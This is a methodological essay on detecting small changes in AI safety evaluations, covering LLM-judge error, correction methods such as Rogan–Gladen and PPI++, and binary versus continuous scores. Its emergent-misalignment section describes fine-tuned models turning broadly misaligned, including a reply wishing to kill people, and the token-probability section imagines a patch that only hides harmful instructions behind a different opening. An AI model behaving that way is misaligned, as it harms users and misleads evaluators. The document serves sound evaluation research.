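A judge's general strictness would cancel completely in a comparison between two versions if it added the same amount to every score. It may not cancel completely in a comparison of failure rates, because a stricter judge changes the verdict on borderline replies, and one version may produce more of them than the other.

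In Zhang's published rates, the amount of cancellation varies between pairs of models. Across the twelve wordings, the failure rates of GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each had a standard deviation of about 6 points, but the difference between them had a standard deviation of only 2.4, because a wording that raised one rate usually raised the other by a similar amount. Little cancelled for DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4.1, because GPT-4.1's rate barely moved. The standard deviation was 8.8 points for DeepSeek's rate and 8.2 for the difference. DeepSeek had the higher failure rate under every wording, by 10 to 32 points.

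Two versions of one model will often produce similar numbers of borderline replies, but a patch that turns clear failures into partial ones changes that number. Correcting for judging errors requires knowing how each judge's sensitivity and specificity differ between versions.

If the judge has changed since the last evaluation, its errors may not cancel when the two scores are compared. In Ayyagari's data, switching the judge from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 reversed the ranking within about 5 of the 45 pairs of models on Arena-Hard. Evaluators can avoid this problem by storing the old model's outputs and having the current judge grade them again.

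A statistical model can also estimate differences between judges as part of the comparison. In *Skewed Score*, Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025) propose Bayesian generalised linear models for this, which work in the same way as those in the UK AI Security Institute's HiBayES software. To compare two versions, an evaluator could include effects for the version, the judge, each combination of the two, and features of the reply such as its length. According to the institute, researchers can then evaluate models and check the quality of their judges in one analysis. *Quantifying Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apparently a later version of the work, lists biases that the method can measure, including a preference for longer outputs and for outputs from the judge's own model family.

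Such corrections depend on what the evaluator counts as bias. If the new version writes longer replies and the judge flags more of them, the correction can attribute the increase to length. But a longer harmful reply may contain more dangerous detail, and removing the effect of length would then hide a real change.

### Dividing the budget

Having the same judge grade the same outputs again is rarely the best use of money. At Gemini's flip rate on Arena-Hard, unlimited regrading would reduce the standard error by 5%, while doubling the number of items would reduce it by 29%. Running the model again on the same items reduces both output noise and rerun noise, so it is usually a better use of money than regrading. The exception is an agent task where a run costs far more than a grading.

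The choice between items and judges depends on how large the evaluation already is. Suppose every judge grades every output, and let G be the number of items that one judge could grade for both versions if the whole budget went on grading. Leaving aside smaller terms, the best number of judges is

J = √(2σ²(vj) × G / s),

where s is the sum of the two versions' single-run variances. With the earlier invented figures, a rise from 2% to 3% and a version × judge effect of 0.5 points, this gives one judge for G = 1,000 and about three for G = 10,000.

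But the evaluator can divide the items among the judges instead of having every judge grade every output, as long as the same judge grades both versions' replies to each item. The version × judge term is still divided by the number of judges, and the number of judge calls stays the same. The table compares these designs for G = 10,000, assuming that collecting both versions' replies to an item costs as much as having one judge grade them.

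| Design | Items | Standard error | Detectable change |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 5,000 | 0.77 points | 2.2 points |
| Three judges, each grading everything | 2,500 | 0.60 points | 1.7 points |
| Three judges, each grading a third | 5,000 | 0.51 points | 1.4 points |
| Ten judges, each grading a tenth | 5,000 | 0.38 points | 1.1 points |

(Example figures, without any gain from pairing items.)

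The calculation assumes that all the judges are about equally good and make independent mistakes. Adding a weak judge can increase disagreement more than averaging reduces it, as Anand's nine-judge panel showed. Judges from the same company also tend to agree with each other. In a separate test with five open models, Anand found 2.17 times as much disagreement between model families as within them, so ten judges from one family may reduce noise far less than ten independent judges would.

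Dividing the items also makes it harder to see how the judges differ, because each grades different outputs. Messing recommends starting with a small pilot in which every judge grades every output. For each judge, the evaluator calculates the difference between the two versions' failure rates. The variance of those differences across judges, minus the part due to the small number of items, estimates 2σ²(vj). With three judges, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from about half to six times the estimated one. With ten judges, the range narrows to between 0.7 and 1.8 times.

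## Can a small change be recovered from an imperfect judge?

Averaging over several judges reduces the effect of their individual quirks, but not of the mistakes they share. Correcting those takes human labels. Suppose for now that the human labels are right and that the judge makes mistakes at fixed rates. If θ is the true failure rate, the judge flags a share

p = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity) = (1 − specificity) + J × θ,

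where J = sensitivity + specificity − 1. Statisticians call J Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts have nothing to do with the truth. When θ changes, the term 1 − specificity stays the same, so the flagged share changes by only J times as much.

A hypothetical judge with a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 95% has a J of 0.8. With this judge, a true rise from 2% to 3% appears as a rise from 6.6% to 7.4%, and detecting it takes about 16,000 runs per model, compared with 3,800 for a perfect judge. Shrinking the difference from 1 point to 0.8 would by itself multiply the number of runs by 1/0.8², or about 1.6. The remaining factor of 2.7 comes from false alarms, which make up three quarters of what the judge flags at a failure rate of 2%. Reducing false alarms helps more than catching extra failures, because they add noise but carry no information about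 the change. A specificity of 99% would cut the number of runs to about 6,700, while perfect sensitivity would cut it only to 11,900.

### When the judge treats the two versions differently

Suppose an update leaves the true failure rate at 2% but changes the model's style, and the judge flags 6% of acceptable replies instead of 5%. The measured rate rises from 6.6% to 7.6%, which is more than the real increase produced. A shift in the judge's error rate can also hide a real change. If the true failure rate rises to 3% while the judge's false-positive rate falls from 5% to 4%, the measured rate falls from 6.6% to 6.4%, so a 50% increase in failures looks like a slight improvement.

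Changes in the judge's sensitivity affect the measured failure rate much less than changes in its false-positive rate, because there are few failures for the judge to miss. At a failure rate of 2%, sensitivity would have to change by 40 points to move the measured rate by the same 0.8 points. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) derives the general ratio for methods that assume values for both error rates. At a failure rate of θ, a small mistake in the assumed false-positive rate biases the result (1 − θ)/θ times as much as an equal mistake in the assumed sensitivity, or 49 times as much when θ is 2%.

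Style alone can shift a judge's false-positive rate by several points. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) reports an experiment in which a language model rewrote outputs as lists, news reports or stories. One of these styles raised the false-positive rate of LLaMA Guard, a safety classifier, by 6 points, although the rewriting had almost no effect on human judgments. At a failure rate of 2%, such a shift would add 5.9 points to the measured rate, seven times the signal in the example. An ordinary update is unlikely to restyle every reply so thoroughly, but even a seventh of that effect would be as large as the signal.

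### Correcting a failure rate with human labels

The standard correction comes from epidemiology, where Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 for imperfect screening tests. It solves the equation above for the true rate:

θ = (p − (1 − specificity)) / J.

With a flagged share of 6.6%, this gives (0.066 − 0.05)/0.8, or 2%. In practice the evaluator has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set, meaning outputs that both people and the judge have labelled.

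Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the correction to language-model judges and include the noise from the calibration set. A small error in p changes the result by 1/J times as much. For specificity the multiplier is (1 − θ)/J, and for sensitivity it is −θ/J. The three errors are independent, so their squares add up:

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × sp(1 − sp)/m₀ + θ² × se(1 − se)/m₁] / J².

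Here n is the number of outputs that only the judge has scored, m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of acceptable outputs and failures in the calibration set, and sp and se are specificity and sensitivity.

Suppose the judge scores 16,000 outputs and the calibration set contains 1,000 acceptable outputs and 100 failures. At a failure rate of 2%, the standard error of the estimated rate is 0.88 percentage points, and uncertainty about specificity accounts for 91% of the variance. If the evaluator had instead ignored the judge and had people label 1,100 random outputs, the standard error would have been 0.42 points.

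Lee and colleagues work out when the correction beats human labels alone, assuming unlimited judge scores. With a judge that has 95% sensitivity and specificity, it does so only if the failure rate is between about 6% and 94%. At a failure rate of 2%, both would have to exceed 98%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose between two chatbots' answers, was accurate enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier task for the judge.

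The corrected intervals do at least contain the true value about as often as they should. In simulations of a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, using 1,000 test outputs and 200 calibration labels, intervals from the raw judge scores almost never contained the true rate, while the corrected ones did so about 95% of the time. On Chatbot Arena, Lee and colleagues used a random tenth of the human verdicts for calibration and repeated the analysis 100 times. The 95% intervals for six models' win rates contained the true value 95% to 99% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

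### Prediction-powered inference

Another method estimates the judge's average mistake directly, without separating its two error rates. In an invented example, it works as follows:

1. The judge scores 16,000 outputs and flags 6.6% of them.
2. People label a separate random sample of 1,000 outputs and find 21 failures. The judge flags 68 outputs in the same sample.
3. The judge has therefore overstated the failure rate in the sample by 4.7 points.
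4. Subtracting 4.7 from 6.6 gives an estimate of 1.9%.

This is prediction-powered inference. It is unbiased whatever mistakes the judge makes, provided the labelled sample comes at random from the same kind of outputs. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give its variance as

p(1 − p)/n + (variance of judge label minus human label)/m,

where m is the size of the labelled sample. With the earlier error rates, the standard error is 0.73 points. The 1,000 human labels alone would give 0.44, so here the judge makes the estimate worse. The subtraction brings in all the noise from the judge's false alarms in the sample.

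A refinement called PPI++ avoids this by giving the judge a weight λ:

estimate = human failure rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate on the other outputs − judge's rate in the sample).

Setting λ to 1 gives the basic method, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. The variance is lowest when

λ = [n/(n + m)] × J × θ(1 − θ)/[p(1 − p)],

which is 0.24 in the example. The variance is then

[θ(1 − θ)/m] × [1 − ρ² × n/(n + m)],

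where ρ is the correlation between the judge's labels and the human ones. Here ρ² is 0.20 and the standard error falls to 0.40 points. The 16,000 judge scores are worth about as much as 240 extra human labels. If the judge's specificity were 99%, ρ² would be 0.53 and the scores would be worth about 1,000.

Judges can be much less informative than that. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.18 between GPT-5.2's preferences and those of people comparing chatbot answers. The square of that correlation is about 0.03, so even unlimited verdicts from GPT-5.2 would reduce the number of human labels needed by only about 3%.

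Chen and colleagues prove that, in large samples, no standard method can be more precise than PPI++ without further assumptions. They also prove that the basic version ranks second and the Rogan–Gladen correction last. They simulated sets of 2,000 outputs with human labels for 1% to 10% of them, and judges whose sensitivity and specificity were between 60% and 80%. PPI++ intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than those from the basic version. When sensitivity and specificity were both 60%, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from PPI++.

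They also used real votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with each of three other models, with 414 to 494 votes per pair. A random tenth of the votes served as human labels, and the judge was either GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5.2.

| Method | Width of 90% interval | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| PPI++ | 27 to 30 points | close to 90% |
| Basic prediction-powered inference | 35 to 44 points | slightly above 90% |
| Rogan–Gladen | 76 to 96 points | 100% |

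In some of these comparisons, intervals from the raw judge scores never contained the true win rate. But a tenth of the votes is 41 to 49 labels, and by the ordinary formula those labels alone would give an interval about 24 to 26 points wide. The judges, whose J ranged from 0.14 to 0.46, seem to have added no useful precision, and PPI++ did best mainly because it gave them little weight.

Shen and colleagues accept some bias to get a more accurate estimate from few labels. Their method estimates the failure rate and both judge error rates together by maximum likelihood, but keeps the error rates within 75% intervals calculated from the labelled sample. When they estimated how often Alpaca-7B, a small open model, gave unsafe answers on SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, the mean squared error was about 9% lower than with the best existing methods. Fitting separate judge error rates for high-confidence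 and low-confidence judgements reduced the mean squared error by over 30% when labels were scarce, roughly what 40% more labels would achieve. These experiments estimated the rate for only one model. When comparing two versions, the bias would cancel only if it were similar for both.

### Can one calibration set serve both versions?

If the judge's error rates are the same for both versions, the specificity terms cancel and the corrected difference is simply

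θB − θA = (pB − pA) / J.

The calibration set is then needed only to estimate J, so it can be small. With 16,000 runs per version, a calibration set of 100 failures and 100 acceptable outputs would raise the standard error of the difference only from 0.357 to 0.360 points. But dividing by J enlarges the estimate and its standard error by the same factor, so it does not increase statistical power. The evaluator still needs 16,000 runs per version, and the correction only converts the measured rise of 0.8 points to a true rise of 1 point.

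Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan–Gladen correction works even when the calibration set has a different failure rate from the outputs under test, as long as the judge's error rates are the same on both. In their simulation, the share of correct answers ranged from 25% to 75% in the calibration set and stayed at 50% in the test set. The Rogan–Gladen estimate remained unbiased, but the prediction-powered inference estimate did not, because the judge's average mistake depends on the share of correct answers. This bias is small when the change is small. In the 2% to 3% example, applying the old version's 4.6-point correction to the new version would give 2.8% instead of 3%.

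A shift in the judge's error rates is much more serious. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, derives the bias in the new version's corrected rate when the calibration set comes from the old one:

bias = [θ × (change in sensitivity) − (1 − θ) × (change in specificity)] / J.

In the running example, a one-point fall in specificity would raise the new version's corrected rate by 1.2 points. The raw scores would rise by only 1 point, so the correction would make the false signal larger.

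Fiedler tested this on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam with an answer key, so each model's true accuracy is known. The judge saw each model's reasoning without the final answer and decided whether it led to the correct one. Fiedler used a random third of the questions for calibration. The table shows Gemma 3 12B's accuracy minus Qwen 2.5 7B's, in percentage points, when Mistral Large was the judge. Brackets show 95% intervals. The shared calibration used labels for Qwen's answers only.

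| Method | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw judge scores | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared calibration | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate calibration | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++, separate calibration | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

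In biology, the judge was much worse at assessing Gemma than Qwen (J of 0.09 against 0.38), and shared calibration produced a large, highly significant difference in the wrong direction. PPI++ got the direction right but overstated the gap. The same happened with a second judge, but both judges apparently relied on the same labelled questions, so one unlucky sample could explain both results.

The mathematics result is more worrying for detecting small changes because the warning signs were weak. J was 0.40 for Gemma and 0.52 for Qwen, and the interval for the difference included zero, yet shared calibration turned a tie into a significant loss for Gemma. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between them, but treats an interval that includes zero as necessary, not sufficient, for sharing a calibration set.

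When failures are rare, it is better to compare the two false-positive rates than the two values of J. If specificity falls by one point and sensitivity rises by one, J stays the same while the failure rate appears to rise by more than a point. But detecting a rise in the false-positive rate from 5% to 6% takes about 8,200 human-labelled acceptable outputs per version, more than twice the 3,800 labels needed to detect the rise in failures directly. Fiedler accepts reuse once a judge has been shown to be stable across a set of models. That can save labels when an evaluator expects large differences, but showing stability to within a fraction of a point takes more labels than it saves.

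### Which labels to buy for a comparison

The table shows how many human labels each method needs to detect the rise from 2% to 3%, using the same invented judge.

| Method | Human labels per version | Valid if the judge treats the versions differently? |
|---|---|---|
| Shared Rogan–Gladen calibration | about 100, plus 16,000 judge scores | No |
| Separate Rogan–Gladen calibration | over 11,000 | Yes |
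| Basic prediction-powered inference | about 7,900 | Yes |
| Human labels only | about 3,800 | Yes |
| PPI++ | about 2,900 | Yes |
| Extra labels for flagged outputs | about 1,300 | Yes |

(Example figures. The last five rows assume separate items for each version, and all of them except human labels only assume unlimited judge scores.)

The last row uses the judge to decide which outputs people should read. The evaluator divides each version's outputs into those the judge flagged and those it passed, has people label a random sample from each group, and calculates

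failure rate = share flagged × failure rate among flagged + share passed × failure rate among passed.

Flagged outputs are about 7% of the total but should get about a third of the human labels, because people's verdicts on them vary most. Shen and colleagues' stratified method can similarly direct labels to groups of outputs whose labels are more uncertain. If an update makes the judge flag more acceptable outputs, the flagged group grows and its failure rate falls, so the estimate stays unbiased.

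The evaluator can't skip the outputs the judge passed, since an update might produce failures that the judge no longer recognises. In the example, people would find only about three or four failures per version among some 840 passed outputs. With so few failures, the figure of 1,300 labels is approximate, and an interval based on the normal approximation would be unreliable.

Having people label both versions' replies to the same items can save about as much labelling without a judge. In the earlier paired comparison, the new version shared eight of the old version's ten failures. If the overlap is the same here, detecting the rise takes human labels for both versions on about 1,400 shared items, instead of 3,800 separate items per version.

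*Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) shows how to add a judge to such a paired design. For each labelled item, the evaluator subtracts one version's human label from the other's. The evaluator uses the judge's scores for both replies, and the difference between those scores, only to reduce the noise in the average human difference. This multiplies the required number of labels by 1 − (1 − π)R², where π is the share of items that people have labelled and R² is the share of the variance in the human differences that the judge's scores explain. If R² were 0.3 (an invented value) and π were close to zero, the 1,400 items would fall to about 1,000. Zhang and colleagues used eight benchmarks to test their method for estimating one model's accuracy, but they present the version for differences only as theory.

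For detecting a small change, the most useful labels are therefore fresh ones on both versions' replies, preferably to the same items. Extra labels on an old calibration set mostly improve the estimate of J, which matters little for a comparison. The evaluator also has to fix the sampling plan in advance. According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), most methods that combine judge scores with human labels assume that the choice of what to label does not depend on earlier results, although newer versions relax this.

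These calculations all treat human labels as correct, which Lee and colleagues list as a limitation of their own analysis. If labellers wrongly marked 1% of one version's acceptable replies as failures and 2% of the other's, the error would be as large as the change under study. Hiding which version produced each reply removes one possible cause of this difference, but labellers can still respond to the replies' style.

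## Does a continuous score detect a change with fewer runs than a pass rate?

In the calculations so far, every run is either a pass or a failure, so a reply that barely fails counts the same as one that gives full instructions for making a weapon. A judge can instead grade each reply on a scale from, for example, 0 to 100, and the evaluator can compare the two versions' average scores. Whether this saves runs depends on how the update changes the replies.

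If the scores of both versions have about the same spread, the earlier planning formula simplifies to

n per model = 15.7 / (change / noise)²,

where the change is the difference between the true average scores and the noise is the standard deviation of a single run's score. For a rise in the failure rate from 2% to 3%, the change is 0.01, the noise is about 0.156 and the ratio is 0.064, which gives the usual 3,800 runs. An instrument with twice the ratio needs a quarter of the runs. The units cancel, so the ratio can compare a failure rate with a grade out of 100.

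Low noise is useful only if the score also responds to the change being measured. A judge that gives every reply 50 points has no noise, but it will never detect a change. Real tests can have a milder form of this problem. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) points out that yes-or-no scores vary most around 50%, so a test on which models guess among four options and score about 25% looks steadier than one on which they answer half the questions correctly, whether or not it is a better test.

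### What a cut-off costs

Suppose a judge's harm scores follow a normal distribution, and the evaluator sets the failure threshold so that 2% of replies fail. If an update makes every reply worse by 0.17 standard deviations, the failure rate rises to 3%. Detecting this change takes 3,800 runs per model using the failure rate, but a little over 500 using the average score.

Applying the cut-off loses so much information because a small shift changes only the labels of replies near the cut-off, and few replies are that far out in the tail. For very small shifts, a pass rate keeps a fraction φ(z)²/[p(1 − p)] of the information in the scores, where p is the share of replies beyond the cut-off and φ(z) is the height of the normal curve at the cut-off.

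| Replies beyond the cut-off | Information kept |
|---|---|
| 50% | 64% |
| 10% | 34% |
| 2% | 12% |
| 0.1% | 1% |

Medical researchers know this problem from "responder analyses", which turn a measurement such as weight loss into a yes-or-no outcome. Snapinn and Jiang (2007), in *Responder analyses and the assessment of a clinically relevant treatment effect*, calculated how many patients per group are needed to detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two groups' averages with 90% power. Comparing the averages takes 526. Comparing the shares of patients who reach a cut-off takes 827 if the cut-off is midway between the averages, and 4,053 if only 1.8% of one group and 2.9% of the other reach it.

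The pattern also appears in actual trials. Erik (2026), in *The stupidity, the criminal vandalism, the wanton destruction of information*, describes a study with Stephen Senn and Frank Harrell of 21,435 randomised trials, two thirds of which had a yes-or-no outcome. Those trials had larger samples on average, but also larger standard errors and fewer significant results. They studied different treatments and outcomes from the other trials, so the comparison is only indirect evidence of the information lost by dichotomising. Dichotomising is commonly defended on the grounds that the final decision is yes or no anyway. A reader replied in a comment on the post that a track coach times runners in seconds, even though each runner either makes the team or doesn't.

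An evaluator who has to report a failure rate can still use the scores to estimate it. *Analysis of responder-based endpoints* (Wason, McMenamin and Dodd, 2020) describes a method that keeps the yes-or-no definition but uses the underlying measurements, which has the same benefit as increasing the sample size by over 30%. A simple version fits a normal curve to the harm scores and calculates the share of the curve beyond the cut-off. At a failure rate of 2%, this needs about 37% as many runs as counting failures. But the estimate depends mostly on ordinary replies, and it will be wrong if the worst replies don't follow the same curve.

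### Changes that an average misses

A pass rate can detect a change with fewer runs than an average score when an update makes a few replies much worse and leaves nearly all the others as they were. Suppose the harm scores of a random 1% of runs rise by three standard deviations. The average score then rises by 0.03 standard deviations, which takes about 17,000 runs per model to detect, or 18,000 after allowing for the extra spread. If the cut-off fails the worst 2% of the old model's runs, the failure rate rises from 2% to 2.8%, which takes about 5,600 runs per model to detect. A stricter cut-off, three standard deviations above the old average, would need about 2,400.

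The evaluator can't know the best cut-off in advance. Trying several and reporting the most favourable one produces extra false alarms, so the cut-off has to be set in the plan.

An average score also can't detect a change that affects only the spread of scores, however many runs are used. If an update raises the standard deviation of the harm scores by 10% without changing their average, the share of replies beyond the cut-off rises from 2% to 3.1%. Comparing failure rates would detect this with about 3,200 runs per model. Snapinn and Jiang discuss the same situation in medicine, where it suggests that a treatment helps some patients and harms others. They recommend comparing the full distributions of scores.

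Harm scores are often not normally distributed, because a model that refuses most harmful requests gets the lowest score on most runs. Suppose that every acceptable reply scores 0 and that failures have an average severity of 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5 (invented figures). If the failure rate rises from 2% to 3% but average severity stays the same, detecting the change takes 3,800 runs per model by counting failures and 4,800 by averaging the scores. Grading severity only adds noise in this case, because severity varies between failures but its average hasn't changed. If instead the rate stays at 2% and every failure becomes 0.5 points more severe, averaging detects the change with about 5,800 runs per model, while counting can't detect it with any number of runs.

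In a comment under his post, Erik suggests two separate analyses for data with many zeros, one of how many patients have any symptoms and one of how many symptoms those patients have. A safety evaluation could similarly report the failure rate and the average severity of the failures.

A pilot can show which kind of score suits an evaluation. The evaluator scores two versions that are known to differ, such as a model before and after part of its safety training, and calculates the change-to-noise ratio for each kind of score. The known difference should resemble the changes the evaluator worries about. Two versions that differ slightly on every reply would favor the average score, even if the real danger is a rare and severe failure.

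### Scores averaged over the judge's probabilities

Before a judge writes a grade, it computes a probability for each possible grade. Evaluators usually keep only the written grade. Suppose the judge gives one reply a 60% probability of an 8 and a 40% probability of a 7, and gives another reply 60% for an 8 and 40% for a 9. The most likely grade is 8 for both, but the probability-weighted averages are 7.6 and 8.4. *TrustJudge* (2025) proves that pairs like this exist for any set of possible grades.

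For yes-or-no verdicts, *Auditing the Judge* (2026) uses the score

q = P(yes) / [P(yes) + P(no)],

where each probability includes every token that expresses that verdict. It describes the sampled verdict as a one-bit degradation of this score.

The average of q is the share of outputs the judge would flag if it sampled its verdicts from those probabilities. Using q therefore measures the same change as before and removes only the noise from rerunning the judge. In the earlier examples, this would save between a tenth and a quarter of the runs. Larger savings require q, or a grade, to separate better from worse replies among those with the same verdict.

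Some evidence suggests that an LLM judge is more accurate when its possible grades are averaged, weighted by their probability. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) tested four judges on pairs of replies, measuring accuracy as how often a judge favoured the reply that people preferred, with a tie counting as half. The weighted average was more accurate than the most likely judgment in 92 of 120 comparisons. When GPT-4o graded replies from 1 to 9 without first writing an explanation, weighting raised its accuracy on RewardBench, a set of nearly 3,000 pairs, from 84% to 88%. The gain on the safety questions was smaller, from 88.5% to 89.7%.

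Much of the improvement came from breaking ties. GPT-4o's most likely grade was the same for both replies in 17% of pairs, and in those pairs the weighted average was higher for the right reply 72% of the time. With a finer scale of 1 to 99, ties rose to 20%.

Weighting grades by their probability helped less when the judge wrote out its reasoning before grading, because most of the probability then fell on one grade. With reasoning, the typical standard deviation of GPT-4o's grade probabilities was 0.039 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.103 without it, and weighting improved accuracy by 2.3 points instead of 4.

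*JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) also finds that weighted scores usually do better, but that the best range of grades varies between judges and datasets. An evaluator should therefore choose the range in a pilot and keep it for both versions. Both studies test how well the scores match a reference, not how many runs they save when a model changes.

A more sensitive score also picks up the judge's biases more easily. If the judge scored the new version's harm 0.17 standard deviations lower only because its tone was politer, about 500 runs per version would usually be enough to make the new version look significantly safer.

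### How a boundary score moved a result by 15 points

Research on emergent misalignment shows how much a cut-off can distort a result. Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that appears after fine-tuning (further training) on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code. In a common test for it, a judge grades each reply from 0 to 100 for coherence and for alignment with human values. A reply counts as misaligned if it scores above 50 for coherence and below 30 for alignment.

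Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, regraded replies from a model that other researchers had fine-tuned on legal data. When they used GPT-4o mini's most likely grade, 26.87% of the replies counted as misaligned if a score of exactly 30 passed and 42.00% if it failed, so about 15% of the replies must have scored exactly 30. When they used probability-weighted grades, which rarely fall exactly on a whole number, the rate was 32.71% under either rule.

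The choice of rule also mattered for models that the researchers had fine-tuned on harmless data:

| Training data | Score of 30 passes | Score of 30 fails | Weighted grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal data | 26.87% | 42.00% | 32.71% |
| Unpopular aesthetic preferences | 3.72% | 9.62% | 5.88% |
| Harmless answers about excrement | 3.15% | 6.78% | 4.52% |

In the second row, the weighted rate comes from 54 misaligned replies out of 918 coherent ones. If those replies were independent, the rate's standard error would be about 0.8 points, far less than the 5.9 points between the two rules. The test used only eight prompts, with 150 replies to each, so the real standard error is probably larger.

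Using the same rule for both versions prevents a false 15-point change, but the result can still depend on which rule is used. If an update moved all the replies with a score of 30 down to 29, the failure rate would rise by 15 points under one rule and stay the same under the other. The average weighted grade would shift slightly.

Gupta and colleagues still apply the cut-off of 30 to the weighted grades, so their 32.71% is a pass rate and loses information like any other. It also isn't necessarily the most accurate figure, because weighting can't correct a judge that is too lenient or too strict. *Emergent Misalignment Needs a Reproducible Judge* reports rates of 9.85%, 5.75% and 0.50% from three judges that applied the same cut-off to the same replies. That post recommends showing the rate at every cut-off rather than a single figure, which would also reveal a cluster of replies at the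 boundary.

### The tested model's own probabilities

A continuous score can also come from the model under test. If a safety question has two fixed answers, A and B, then instead of sampling a reply, the evaluator can record the probability that the model gives the unsafe answer. Miller recommends this wherever the answer is a single token and the model doesn't reason first. That probability is the model's expected score on the question, so the average over questions is still the failure rate, without the noise from sampling replies.

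In the earlier planning example, using token probabilities would reduce the number of items needed to detect a two-point change from about 2,550 to about 200, the same number needed with unlimited repeat runs. For a single question, one calculation per model version would show a rise in probability from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. Detecting that rise by sampling takes about 235,000 runs per version.

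For longer answers, researchers choose a fixed text and multiply the probabilities of its tokens. They usually take the logarithm, because the product is tiny, and divide by the length of the text. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) compared models during development using one such score, bits-per-byte, which they calculated from the probability of the correct answer to each test question.

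Signal here is the gap between the best and worst models' scores on a test, divided by the average score. Noise is the standard deviation of one model's score over the last checkpoints of its training, also divided by the average. A comparison of 25 training datasets measured how often small models trained on two of the datasets ranked in the same order as larger models trained on the same data. The ratio of signal to noise was a good guide to which tests gave consistent rankings (a correlation of 0.79), but neither was a good guide alone.

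Switching to bits-per-byte raised the ratio on most tests, and the gains were largest on mathematics and programming problems that small models rarely solve:

| Test | Ratio, usual score | Ratio, bits-per-byte | Consistent rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 1.2 | 7.0 | 46% to 77% |
| Minerva MATH (mathematics) | 1.9 | 88.6 | 51% to 90% |
| MBPP (programming) | 2.0 | 41.8 | 68% to 95% |
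| HellaSwag (common sense) | 11.8 | 14.9 | 74% to 95% |
| PIQA (common sense) | 4.2 | 8.8 | 73.3% to 72.7% |

When a model almost never solves a problem, the probability it assigns to the right answer can rise while its pass rate stays near zero. The same should apply to a model that almost never fails a safety test. An older study, *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024), also found higher signal-to-noise ratios for continuous scores on every test it compared, using models that differed only in training seed.

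These ratios don't directly show how many runs a continuous score would save when testing a safety patch. Heineman and colleagues measure signal as the gap between the two most different of 25 models, which is probably much larger than the effect of a patch, and their noise comes from training. They also define agreement by ranking small and large models on the same score, so high agreement shows that bits-per-byte is consistent across model sizes, but not that it predicts how many problems a model will solve.

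### Where token probabilities mislead

In a safety evaluation, the fixed text would be a harmful answer. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) compared the probabilities that three versions of a Qwen coding model gave to an answer in which the model wishes it could kill dangerous people. The version with ordinary safety training gave this answer a much lower probability than the original model did. After fine-tuning on insecure code, the probability rose back to near the original model's.

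This comparison needs no sampling and no judge, but it covers only one wording of the misbehavior. If a patch taught a model never to begin with "Sure, here is", the probability of any harmful text with that opening would fall sharply, even if the model now gave the same instructions after "Of course". A score can therefore have an excellent change-to-noise ratio without tracking the harm that matters.

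Logarithms can also exaggerate changes that no user would notice. A rise in a text's probability from one in a trillion to one in a billion changes the log-probability as much as a rise from 0.1% to 100%. Averaging the probabilities themselves avoids this, but a few prompts with high probabilities then account for most of the average and most of its noise.

Token probabilities are less useful for models that reason before answering, because the final answer depends on reasoning that can differ between runs. Once the reasoning is complete, the probability of the unsafe answer is often close to 0 or 1, so it adds little information beyond the answer itself. To estimate the failure rate, the evaluator has to sample many chains of reasoning, which brings back the noise that token probabilities were supposed to remove. Token probabilities are even harder to use with agents, because their failures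 can take many steps and have no single answer token.

Access to token probabilities is often limited as well. Gupta and colleagues could not obtain them for GPT-5 mini from OpenAI's interface, and *Auditing the Judge* mentions a commercial interface that returns only the 20 most likely tokens. That limit may matter little when a judge chooses between yes and no. But a harmful first word with a probability of 1 in 10,000 can fall outside the top 20, and then the evaluator has no probability to compare.

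## Are measures of classification accuracy suited to detecting change?

Safety researchers often judge an instrument by how well it distinguishes between cases, such as harmful and acceptable replies, or safer and less safe models. Accuracy, F1, AUROC and g-mean² all measure this ability. An instrument can have it and still fail to detect a change in a model, for reasons that medical researchers worked out long before language models existed.

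### Telling cases apart and registering change

In *A methodological framework for assessing health indices*, Kirshner and Guyatt (1985) distinguish three purposes of a health questionnaire: telling patients apart, predicting an outcome, and measuring change over time. They argue that these purposes often call for conflicting choices of questions. Suppose every patient with a certain disease has trouble climbing stairs. A question about stairs can't tell these patients apart, but it may show the benefit of a treatment better than any other question.

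*Measuring health status* (Guyatt, Kirshner and Jaeschke, 1992) describes both telling people apart and measuring change in terms of a ratio of signal to noise. The signal for telling people apart is the difference between them, and a reliability coefficient summarises the ratio. For measuring change, the signal is the change within a person, and the ratio is called responsiveness.

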